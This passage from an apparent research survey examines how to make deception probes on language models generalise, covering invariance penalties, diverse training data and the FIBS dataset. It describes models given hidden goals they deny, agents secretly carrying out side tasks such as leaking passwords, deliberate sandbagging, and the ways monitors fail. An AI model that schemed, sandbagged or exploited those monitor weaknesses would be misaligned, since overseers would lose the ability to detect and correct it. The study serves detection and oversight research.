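The mathematics is the same whether a feature vector comes from a picture or a sentence. Balancing the groups in a safety dataset should reduce a probe's reliance on the shortcut that defines them, provided the dataset has all four groups, enough examples in each and accurate labels. Mixing ally and rival trials seems to have had this effect in Jayabahu's game.

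The size of the gains is less clear. In the image benchmarks, researchers usually fine-tune the network on the task before fitting the last layer, so its features already contain a strong signal for bird type or hair colour. Developers don't normally train language models to represent deception, and lying was among the weakest features in *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. Learning a weak feature takes more examples, so having so few in the rare groups may limit the gains.

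High worst-group accuracy also doesn't show that a classifier will transfer to other kinds of data, because the standard benchmarks test on new examples from the same dataset and groups. A deception probe could do well on all four groups of a role-play dataset and still fail on sandbagging. The CelebA result with glasses is closer to a transfer test, and group DRO did badly on it.

A first experiment on language models would take little work because the Redwood researchers' 663 pairs of features already have labels for both features in every passage. Someone could remove most of the conflicting passages and compare ordinary training, equal weights and group DRO on the same activations. A more useful experiment for safety would be to train probes on several deception datasets with known groups and test them on another dataset not used for training or choosing the settings.

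## IRM-style objectives: keeping only what predicts in every dataset

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to make a probe use only the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Here, each dataset counts as an environment. If deceptive answers were much longer than honest ones in one dataset and only slightly longer in another, length would predict deception in both but to different degrees, so IRM is meant to make the probe ignore it. Group DRO requires someone to identify the shortcut and label every example with it, whereas IRM only requires a record of which dataset each example came from.

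### How two datasets can expose a shortcut

In Colored MNIST, the concept is a digit's shape and the shortcut is its colour. Shape matches the label in 75% of examples in both training environments, while colour matches it in 90% of examples in the first and 80% in the second. In a third environment, not used for training, the correlation reverses and colour matches the label in only 10% of examples.

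Write each feature as +1 or −1, and suppose that the two features make their errors independently and that both labels are equally common. Logistic regression then gives a feature the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often it matches the label:

| | First environment | Second environment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the concept | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Best weight on the shortcut | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.73 |

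Ordinary training on both environments gives the shortcut more weight than the concept, so the probe follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is 90% and 80% in the two training environments and 10% after the reversal. A probe that uses only the concept is 75% accurate in all three environments.

The table also shows how to tell the two features apart without knowing which is which. The best weight on the concept is the same in both environments, while the best weight on the shortcut changes. IRM turns this into a problem with two levels. Let φ be a function that keeps some features of the activation h and discards the rest, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for

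min over φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w · φ(h)), where w must also minimise R_e(w · φ(h)) in every single environment.

If φ keeps the shortcut, no w meets the condition, because the best weight is 2.20 in the first environment and 1.39 in the second. If φ keeps only the concept, w = 1.10 meets it. Discarding every feature also meets it, since a probe with no information performs equally badly in every environment. The outer problem is therefore needed to pick the solution with the lowest loss.

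### Two penalties that make the idea practical

The two-level problem is hard to solve, because checking any candidate φ means finding the best w in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called IRMv1, which only checks whether the probe's scores have the right scale. It multiplies every score by a number π and measures how the loss would change if π moved slightly away from 1:

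Σ_e [R_e(w) + λ · (slope of R_e(π · w) at π = 1)²]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probe that uses only the shortcut, with the weight of 1.73, gives scores that are too small for the first environment, where the slope is −0.087, and too large for the second, where it is +0.087. The squared slope is 0.0075 in each. For the probe that uses only the concept, both slopes are zero.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty called V-REx, on the variance of the losses:

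Σ_e R_e(w) + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

A probe that relies on the shortcut has a lower loss where the shortcut is more reliable, so its losses differ. These are the accuracies in the example, with the average loss in brackets:

| Probe | Shortcut right 90% of the time | 80% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% (0.29) | 80% (0.42) | 10% (1.38) |
| Concept only | 75% (0.56) | 75% (0.56) | 75% (0.56) |

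Equal losses remove the shortcut here. Let A be the average loss on examples where the shortcut is right and B the average loss where it is wrong. The losses in the two training environments are 0.9A + 0.1B and 0.8A + 0.2B. They differ by 0.1(B − A), so they are equal only if A equals B, which requires a weight of zero on the shortcut.

The word "extrapolation" fits because the loss after the reversal, 0.1A + 0.9B, equals eight times the second training loss minus seven times the first. The two training losses differ by only 0.14, but extending that trend to the reversal gives a loss of 1.38. Group DRO with the two environments as its groups would not fix this, because it would fit the second environment, where the shortcut still gets more weight than the concept.

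Both penalties make the probe worse on the training data, but only if they are strong. In this example, the concept-only probe beats the ordinary one on the V-REx objective only when β exceeds about 89.

V-REx also has a problem when some datasets are harder than others. Krueger and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish a poor fit from noise that no predictor could remove. If a sandbagging dataset had many wrong labels and a role-play dataset had few, V-REx would push the probe to do worse on role-play until the losses matched. IRMv1 has an advantage here because it doesn't require equal losses.

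V-REx did better than IRM in versions of Colored MNIST where the mix of classes, digits or colour shades also differed between environments. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the most severe levels, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in only 2 to 24% of trials, so its success depended heavily on tuning.

### Using deception datasets as environments

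For a safety probe, the environments could be datasets of role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The probe might detect lies in role-play by their dramatic style and in sandbagging by the format of the answers. IRM could reduce the weight on both cues without anyone having to identify them, if each cue has a different relation to deception in the other datasets.

A result from Yoo and Skapars suggests why one dataset may not be enough to identify the components that transfer. They ranked the components of their role-play activations by how heavily a role-play probe relied on them, then trained a new probe on the top-ranked ones. The new probe transferred about as well as one trained on the full activations, so a large weight did not indicate that a component would work on other datasets. Comparing the best weights across several datasets might identify the components that do.

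Nobody seems to have tried this, as a search in December 2026 found no results for IRM or V-REx on probes for safety or truth. In the research proposal *Testing and Improving the Generalisation of Probe-Based Monitors*, Adrians Skapars asks whether IRM, ensembles, non-linear probes or mixing datasets can improve how probes generalise. His later paper with Yoo studies the selection of components instead. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Skapars notes in the proposal that training simple probes on existing activations doesn't need a GPU.

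There are three reasons to doubt that IRM would work well on probes.

### A shortcut that every dataset shares

IRM removes features whose relation to the label changes between datasets. If researchers produce the lies in every dataset by instructing the model to lie, the instruction predicts the label equally well in all of them. The best weight on the instruction is then the same in each dataset, so neither penalty discourages the probe from using it.

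This can happen even with an imperfect shortcut. If the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments of the example, ordinary training would give it a weight of 2.20, which is the best weight in both. The slopes would be zero and the losses would be equal, so IRMv1 and V-REx would produce the same probe as ordinary training.

The lie probe in *Rift* is a realistic case, because it may have learned a template shared by all the lies about geography, science and history. IRM with the three subjects as environments would not penalise the probe, whether it had learned deception or the template.

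More datasets help only if the shortcut's relation to the label varies among them, so IRM too needs examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label. A shortcut that is right 80% of the time in one dataset is wrong on the other 20%, and IRM relies on those examples. If a shortcut and a concept agree on every example in every dataset, no penalty can separate them.

### More shortcuts than datasets

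Even when every shortcut varies, several of them can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose that deceptive answers differ from honest ones in length and formality, with the same amount of random variation in both. The numbers below are the differences between the two classes:

| Dataset | Length | Formality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training dataset | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second training dataset | 1 | 3 | 4 |
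| New dataset | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Neither length nor formality has a stable relation to deception, but their sum predicts it equally well in both training datasets. IRM would therefore keep the sum, which ranks examples in the new dataset backwards. Adding a third training dataset with differences of 2 and 1 would make the problem visible. The sum would be 3 there, unlike in the first two datasets, and no other combination of the two features would have the same relation to the label in all three.

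*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves this in general. In its model, some features have the same distribution for each label in every environment, while the others, which take up d dimensions, have means that change between environments. With more than d environments, a linear IRM solution uses only the stable features, except in rare special cases. With d or fewer, a solution that uses the changing features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower loss than the probe IRM is meant to find, so the best solution to the IRM objective relies on shortcuts. The proof assumes unlimited data in each environment, so collecting more examples from the same environments would not help. The paper also shows similar results for V-REx.

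The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. A combination of shortcuts has d adjustable weights, and each environment adds one equation that those weights must satisfy for the combination to look stable. If there are no more equations than weights, some choice of weights usually satisfies them all.

The number of datasets IRM needs is a serious problem for deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten deception datasets, which is a large collection for this field. If a probe could use each of the 37 features in the Redwood experiments as a separate shortcut, IRM would need 38 datasets to rule out every combination. With ten, 28 independent directions that mix in shortcuts would remain. Each new dataset rules out one more direction, though, so IRM might still reduce the reliance on shortcuts without removing it.

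Rosenfeld and colleagues also study non-linear predictors and get worse results. They construct a predictor that ignores the shortcut on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinary classifier on data far from the training set. If the correlations reverse in that distant data, its accuracy is close to zero. A linear probe can't switch behaviour between regions like this, so the result matters mainly for monitors built from neural networks.

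### A penalty that disappears when the probe fits everything

In the worked example, the shortcut is wrong on 10 or 20% of the training examples, and the probe can't avoid those errors. A real probe often has enough weights to follow the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' classifiers did. Its training loss is then near zero in every environment.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that a low loss forces the IRMv1 penalty to be small. If the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change with π. For instance, if the probe gives every example a score of 10 on the correct side, the average loss is about 0.00005 and the penalty is about 0.0000002. The V-REx penalty also becomes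 small, because losses that are all close to zero can't vary much.

The result is the same whether the probe learned the concept or learned the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Raising λ doesn't help much either, because once a probe separates the training data, scaling up all its weights shrinks the loss and eventually the penalty, without changing how it ranks examples.

A strong penalty on large weights might help, because it would stop the probe from fitting every exception, as it did for group DRO. Calculating the invariance penalty on examples held out from each dataset might also help, because the probe can't have memorised them. Yoshida and Slavakis instead give extra weight to the environments with the largest penalties. They report better results than earlier versions of IRM on four image datasets, but their method would still have little to penalise if a probe fit all its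 environments perfectly.

### The record against ordinary training

The best-known test of these methods is DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Both had worked on the original IRM paper. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets, holding out one environment for testing each time. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. When they chose the settings using only the training environments, IRM averaged 66.0% and ordinary training 67.0%.

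Colored MNIST shows how much the method of choosing settings matters. These accuracies are averages over three tests, each with a different environment left out, and the correlation is reversed in only one of the three environments:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
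| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's large advantage appears only in the last row, where the researchers picked the best of 20 random settings using data from the test environment. Developers can't choose settings this way for a kind of deception they have never seen.

The worked example shows why the other ways of choosing the penalty fail. On held-out examples from the two training environments, the ordinary probe scores 85% and the concept-only probe 75%. Choosing the more accurate probe therefore means setting the penalty to zero, which removes the benefit of IRM. Holding out a whole training environment doesn't help either, because a shortcut probe trained on the first environment scores 80% on the second, still above 75%. These methods choose correctly only if the shortcut does worse than the concept in at least some of the validation environments.

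Earlier results on the reversed environment look much better. Krueger and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.7% for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM, against 17.1% for ordinary training, but they used the settings from the original IRM work and mark some of their results as tuned on the test set. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.5% for IRM, 20.3% for V-REx and 21.1% for ordinary training on the same environment. Guessing would give 50%, so the models trained with all three methods had learned to rely on colour.

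DomainBed may be an unfair test of IRM, because most of its datasets have no shortcut that reverses. A typical task is to recognise a dog in both photographs and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. IRM has little to offer there. On those six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind ordinary training on average, even with settings chosen on the test environment. Colored MNIST is the more relevant comparison for deception probes, which often rank examples in new datasets backwards. IRM is most promising on Colored MNIST, but its success there also depends most on test data.

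Later work has not changed this conclusion much. Yoshida and Slavakis write that IRMv1 and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists results on two image benchmarks: 83.5% for IRM and 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, and 78.5% for IRM and 77.5% for ordinary training on VLCS. These figures come from older papers, so they are not new evidence. *EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for detecting emotions from phone and wearable data, still uses IRM and V-REx as standard comparison methods.

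### Truth as what stays the same across sources

In November 2026, one of IRM's inventors defended the idea behind the method in *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), while conceding that the evidence for the method is limited. Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds up across different sources and situations. A language model's probability for the statement is a poor guide, because a falsehood becomes probable if it appears often enough in the training text. For example, a model trained to predict text that kept repeating that Berlin is the capital of France would learn to say so, whereas a person would reject the claim because encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers all contradict it.

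Lopez-Paz blames IRM's weak results partly on training with labels, which carry very little information about why an answer is right, so many different rules fit the same labels. Probes have the same limitation, since they learn from labels such as "honest" and "deceptive". He suggests using a language model's written answers instead, by asking the model the same question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers and their reasoning have in common. He reports no experiments on this proposal, and it depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer.

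The argument does suggest a way to choose environments for a truth probe. Asking for a flat-earther's opinion changes which answer complies with the prompt, but not whether the earth is flat. Varying the persona across environments therefore varies the relation between compliance and truth, as IRM requires.

Environments that separate truth from common belief are harder to find, which is the problem Levinstein and Herrmann raised about labelled data. Common belief would predict the label in every dataset, so IRM would keep it. Lopez-Paz acknowledges a similar limit in his own proposal. Different prompts to one model are not independent sources, because they can't reveal an error that runs through all its training text. He suggests adding other models, retrieved documents or experiments, but accepts that there is no general recipe for choosing environments.

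Researchers may not need IRM if they can find environments that reverse a shortcut. Suppose we add the reversed environment from the worked example to the training set, with as many examples as each of the others. The shortcut now matches the label in 60% of all examples, and ordinary training gives it a weight of only 0.41, compared with 1.10 for the concept. The probe therefore follows the concept and is 75% accurate in all three environments. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly improved their truth probe by ordinary training on data that included prompts with instructions to give wrong answers. In this simple setting, IRM improves accuracy only if the shortcut's reliability varies between datasets but is still higher on average than the concept's.

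## Diverse training data: how far it carries a probe

Ordinary training on data from sufficiently different sources can weaken a shortcut that nobody has identified. A surface feature that predicts the label in only one source gets less weight when one probe has to fit them all. This approach is easier for developers than the other remedies because it needs no list of shortcuts, no group labels and no penalty. But "more diverse data" can mean more examples, more sources, more writing styles or a wider range of harmless examples, and these don't help equally.

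### How pooling dilutes a shortcut

Suppose that each of K sources has its own shortcut, which matches the label perfectly there and does not vary in the other sources. As in the earlier examples, the concept vector b has length 1, each shortcut vector has length 3, and all of them are perpendicular. If every source supplies the same number of examples, the difference-of-means probe is

w = b + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)/K

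All the sources push w towards b, but only one pushes it towards any given shortcut. With random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction, these are the AUROCs on new data:

| Number of sources | None of the shortcuts appears in the new data | One shortcut appears, with its relation to the label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
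| no limit | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe ranks the reversed dataset correctly only with more than nine sources, because the shortcut is three times as long as the concept and 3² = 9. A weak concept such as lying could need many more sources. If all the sources share a shortcut, pooling doesn't dilute it, and invariance penalties can't remove it either. But invariance penalties are meant to eliminate a shortcut that varies between sources, which pooling only shrinks.

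Adding training examples from the same sources makes the probe's weights w less noisy but doesn't change them on average. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails using 1 to 10 spam examples. Using 1,750 ordinary emails as negative examples, rather than matching the number of spam emails, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. On spam text messages, which were not in the training data, the gain was only 0.012, and the detection rate at 1% false positives fell by 3 points.

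They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the spam this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Producing 10 or 20 times as much made the probes worse, apparently because they started to detect GPT-4o mini's writing style. The model wrote only spam, so its style predicted the label.

The choice of harmless examples matters too. Apollo Research's role-play probe could not distinguish deceptive responses from unrelated chat, probably because nothing in its training data taught it to score ordinary chat low.

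A single source can be broad enough, though. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probe only on conversations written by GPT-4o, and it still clearly outperformed word statistics on the evaluation datasets.

### Pirates, Shakespeare and sarcasm

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports the clearest success with varied writing styles. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters factual questions, using a system prompt that told them to answer either honestly or with intentional falsehoods. Logistic-regression probes distinguished the honest answers from the false ones with AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every model size.

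Kumar then applied the probes to eight restyled versions of the data: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For two of the models, he also trained new probes on the plain data plus four of the styles:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | all eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| plain and four styles | the same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
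| plain and four styles | the other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Probes do worse on larger models in the first row because the training set was narrow. In the last row, where the training data was more varied, the probe did just as well on the larger model. Each style in the varied data appears with both honest and false answers, so style doesn't predict the label, and logistic regression can turn w away from directions in which style changes the score.

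The four test styles were new to the probe but not very different from the four it was trained on. All eight are exaggerated manners of speaking, and Kumar applied them to the same kind of question under the same kind of instruction. A probe that has learned to ignore pirate speech and slang may need to learn little more to ignore Shakespearean English. Generalizing across these styles is much easier than generalizing from role-play to sandbagging.

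The instruction also predicted the label in every style, so restyling could not weaken it as a shortcut. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. Kumar's probes treated these failed lies like successful ones, as a probe that detects the instruction would.

Probes also failed to transfer between the factual questions, a role-play dataset and MASK. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer caused this by moving the probes for the 12B and 27B models to the layer that worked best on the target dataset, but this didn't help. Training on varied styles therefore fixed a failure caused by style, but there is no sign that it would fix failures caused by a change of domain.

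In *That's Not Natural*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) also found that training on a different domain reduced probe performance more than training on off-policy responses, which come from another source. They compared these with three kinds of response from the model itself: those it gave naturally, under an incentive, and on instruction. The kind of response mattered for some behaviours. They predicted that deception and sandbagging probes trained on off-policy text might fail on a model's own responses.

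### Varied prompts and a better way to combine tokens

Kramár and colleagues varied the attacks and the harmless requests in the training data for Google DeepMind's cyber-attack detectors. The data included single prompts, longer conversations, and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that are easy to mistake for attacks. Four of the nine test sets contained kinds of data missing from training: ordinary traffic with very long prompts, attacks placed in very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that an automated system had devised.

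They conclude that a probe needs both diverse training data and a suitable architecture to generalise broadly. The long prompts show why diverse data alone may not be enough. Suppose that each token of an attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 others has an average score of 2. With the same attack in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses it. Training on more kinds of short prompt won't fix this as long as the probe averages over all tokens.

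Their MultiMax probe scores every token in several ways, takes the highest score from each way, and adds these up. Because it doesn't average over tokens, harmless text can't dilute an attack's score. Training on long prompts could achieve similar results, but at more than ten times the training cost. In this case, a better architecture made up for the lack of long prompts in the training data. The architecture also carries a risk that He and colleagues found with biology questions, where a single technical term could trigger the probe.

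Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained only partly solved, and the methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the detector.

### 163,016 transcripts in 28 families

Hollinsworth and colleagues released FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) in October 2026 to address the shortcut problem with diverse training data. It contains 163,016 transcripts, exactly half of which end with what they call a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes is false.

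In nearly all of these, the conversation itself or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. For instance, a tool reports that a customer's account is on hold, and the assistant tells the customer it is in good standing. Researchers can label such a case without knowing what a particular model believes, so they can reuse the same transcripts for any competent model.

The transcripts fall into 28 families. Nineteen mostly use the follow-up design described earlier, in which "Yes" and "No" can each be honest or false, depending on the answer before it, with subjects including medical exam questions, how-to guides and sycophantic arithmetic. Five families contain turns that models wrote while playing deception games such as Werewolf, negotiating, giving in to social pressure or adopting a disreputable persona. The other four cover special cases, such as misreported tool results and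 documents of up to 190,000 tokens.

Hollinsworth and colleagues started with 455,899 candidate transcripts and kept only those whose labels four language models all agreed with. They then sorted each family into bins by number of messages and by length of the final reply, and dropped transcripts until the share of falsehoods in each bin was within 6 percentage points of the share in the whole set. They capped each family at 8,000 transcripts.

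Besides balancing authorship, they tried to keep the wording of the final reply from revealing the label. A third of the follow-up answers are fixed phrases, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", that are honest in some conversations and false in others.

One shortcut is still possible, because a probe could learn something about how a single model, Gemma 3 27B, lies on request. Two versions of that model wrote 47% of all the final replies in the dataset and most of the falsehoods produced by a hidden instruction.

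### How the linear probes did

The headline results come from the best of four kinds of probe. The linear one, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call LinearEnsemble, has a separate linear probe for each of six layers. Each probe reads a single token near the end of the text, and the final score is the average of their outputs. The axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same six layers at every token of the last exchange. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the linear probe has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.3 million.

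| Test | Linear | Axial |
|---|---|---|
| New FIBS transcripts, Qwen3.5-397B | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| SHADE-Arena, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| BashArena, Kimi K3 | between 0.73 and 0.85 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Denials of a hidden goal, median of eight models | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The 0.925 in the first row is an average over the six layers. This is low, since linear probes often score almost perfectly on the same kind of data they were trained on. The low score may be a good sign, because the task should be harder for a linear probe if balancing removed the easy cues.

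SHADE-Arena and BashArena test AI agents that use tools. In some episodes, the agent's system prompt also tells it to carry out a hidden side task that the user never asked for, such as leaking passwords. The researchers score each step with the follow-up method, using a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They label every step from the start of the side task onwards as positive, and all earlier steps and all steps of honest episodes as negative.

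The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, slightly ahead of the strongest text monitors that saw only the agent's actions. On SHADE-Arena, the linear probe usually came close to the best probe. The four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other on all the larger models except Moonshot's Kimi K3. On Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught more of the side-task steps at a 1% false positive rate than any other detector.

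These tests differ greatly from the training data. FIBS consists mostly of short, artificial conversations, and the tested agents wrote almost none of it. Even so, the failure that Kirch and colleagues predicted for off-policy deception probes did not occur.

Part of the success could still come from a shortcut, because only the side-task episodes contain the instruction to carry out a side task. With Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena, there are 9,482 steps from honest episodes and 3,915 early steps from side-task episodes. A probe that detected only the instruction would rank every positive step above the honest episodes and tie with the early steps, so its AUROC would be

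(9,482 + ½ × 3,915) / 13,397 = 0.85

The linear probe's 0.89 is not much better than this. The same calculation for BashArena gives 0.73, the bottom of the range in the table. The axial probe clearly detects more than the instruction on both benchmarks, and so does the linear probe on Qwen3.5-397B, where the instruction alone would give 0.83 on SHADE-Arena.

The detection rates at 1% false positives are also somewhat generous. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test episodes, and they chose a more specific question for BashArena because the general one caused false alarms there. The choice of question changed the linear probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 by up to 0.12.

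### More rows or more families?

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full training set, with no clear sign of levelling off. They included all 28 families every time and changed only the number of transcripts from each. Going from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the linear probe's AUROC by just 0.003 on Qwen3.5-397B, 0.007 on Kimi K3 and 0.004 on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and only the Qwen3.5-397B gain is clearly different from zero. The axial probe gained between 0.004 and 0.026.

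They also tested variety separately, using 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B, by keeping the number of transcripts fixed and changing the number of families. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one typically raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. With 15,000, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015, and with 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed it by at most 0.005.

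This is surprising for a dataset meant to benefit from its breadth. According to the dilution argument, 28 families should do much better than one if each has a strong shortcut of its own. A plausible explanation is that most families don't have a strong shortcut. The follow-up design balances the replies and the first answers within each family, so a single family already contains the conflicting examples that would otherwise have to come from other families. If this explanation is right, the careful construction of each family matters more than the number of families.

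Another explanation is that most of the families end with a question about the previous answer, as do the agent tests, so the probe may only need to learn to detect false replies to such questions. To tell these explanations apart, one could train one probe on many families without follow-up questions and another on a single family with them.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

The falsehoods in FIBS are visible in the text, so a probe trained on them might not detect a lie about information that only the model has. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this in several ways.

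One test uses 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The linear probe ranked Kimi K3's answers almost perfectly, but it caught only 17% of the false ones when its threshold was set on FIBS to flag 5% of honest transcripts. With its threshold set the same way, the axial probe caught all of them. Neither probe flagged an honest answer.

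In another test, a hint in the prompt leads a model to change a multiple-choice answer it gave ten times out of ten without the hint. At the same 5% threshold, with the model's reasoning removed, the linear probe caught at most 42% of these lies on any model. The axial probe caught 53 to 97% on all but the two weakest models, with false positive rates of at most 7%.

The hardest test uses eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven come from *Did you lie?*, whose own probes had done badly on such models. The researchers refitted the probes for each version on FIBS, with no denials of a hidden goal in the training data. On this test, the linear probe's median AUROC was 0.90, about the same as the axial probe's 0.91.

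Asking the model whether it had lied worked about as well as the axial probe. Comparing the model's probability of admitting to an untruthful answer with its probability of denying it also gave a median AUROC of 0.91. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and asking the model caught 39%. The researchers also kept only lies where the model's written reasoning mentioned the goal, so the model was probably aware of it in these cases.

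Both probes performed poorly on one of the eight models, which deliberately gets mathematics wrong when the question is in English. The axial probe's AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation first included an example of the model getting a question wrong in this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal until the conversation shows it acting on that goal. If so, training the probes on more data would not have helped, because the information was missing from the activations.

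The comparison with *Did you lie?* also gives a rough upper limit on how much FIBS helped. The earlier probe was trained on a model's answers about which country a city is in, given under instructions to lie or be honest. Its median AUROC on the seven shared models was 0.75, and the axial probe's was 0.94 on similar questions. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS scored 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Training on FIBS improved a linear probe by at most about 0.11, at the best layer, which the researchers picked using the test results. The two studies also differ in their questions and in how they read the probe, so this gain may not be due to the data.

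### When more kinds of lie did not help

Two months earlier, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), had reached a much more negative result. It used lies that open-weight models told in 12 settings. The models contradicted facts they had stated correctly before, denied abilities they had, agreed with users' mistakes, or gave false explanations for their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

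AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the same model without any fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't improve the result on new types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap between trained and new types.

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

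| | Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hopkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they trained | probes, with the model unchanged | the model itself, by adding a small set of weights |
| Training examples | about 153,000 | about 5,000 at a time |
| Who wrote the lies | mostly other models | mostly the model being trained |
| How they knew it was a lie | the conversation or common knowledge contradicts it | it contradicts the model's answer under neutral conditions |
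| Quality of the labels | 0.74% wrong, as judged by Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels |
| Furthest test | agents with hidden tasks, models with hidden goals | lie types left out of training |

Off-policy data can't be the main reason detectors fail to transfer. Hopkins and colleagues tested that idea with the models' own lies, and their detectors still failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues used lies that other models wrote, and their probes mostly worked.

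The prompts are a better explanation. In the examples that Hopkins and colleagues show, they often differ between the honest and dishonest cases. In the chess setting, the honest model is told that it is a strong player, while the dishonest one is told that its owners will shut it down if it plays too well. In another setting, a star marks one of the options only in the dishonest case. A detector can learn these cues without learning to tell whether the answer is a lie.

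Combining settings of this kind doesn't necessarily weaken the cues. A linear probe uses one set of weights for every setting, so a cue from one setting competes with the others. A fine-tuned model is much less constrained and can learn a separate cue for each setting, such as threats in the chess games and stars in the quizzes. It may then have no cue it can use in a setting it hasn't seen.

The pattern of transfer fits this explanation. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on the chess games, where the model again pretends to be less capable than it is, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that superficial similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

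But some of the test cases may not be lies in any sense a detector could pick up. A model that follows the star and then gives another reason for its answer may have no access to the real cause. A model playing a company spokesperson may not represent its statements as lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for one kind of sycophancy, 46% of them changed. Even a perfect lie detector would get a mediocre score on such data, so part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.75 may come from the labels rather than the detectors.

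Larger models did well on these datasets without training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Prompts that asked about "the assistant" in the third person generally worked better than prompts that asked a model about its own lies.
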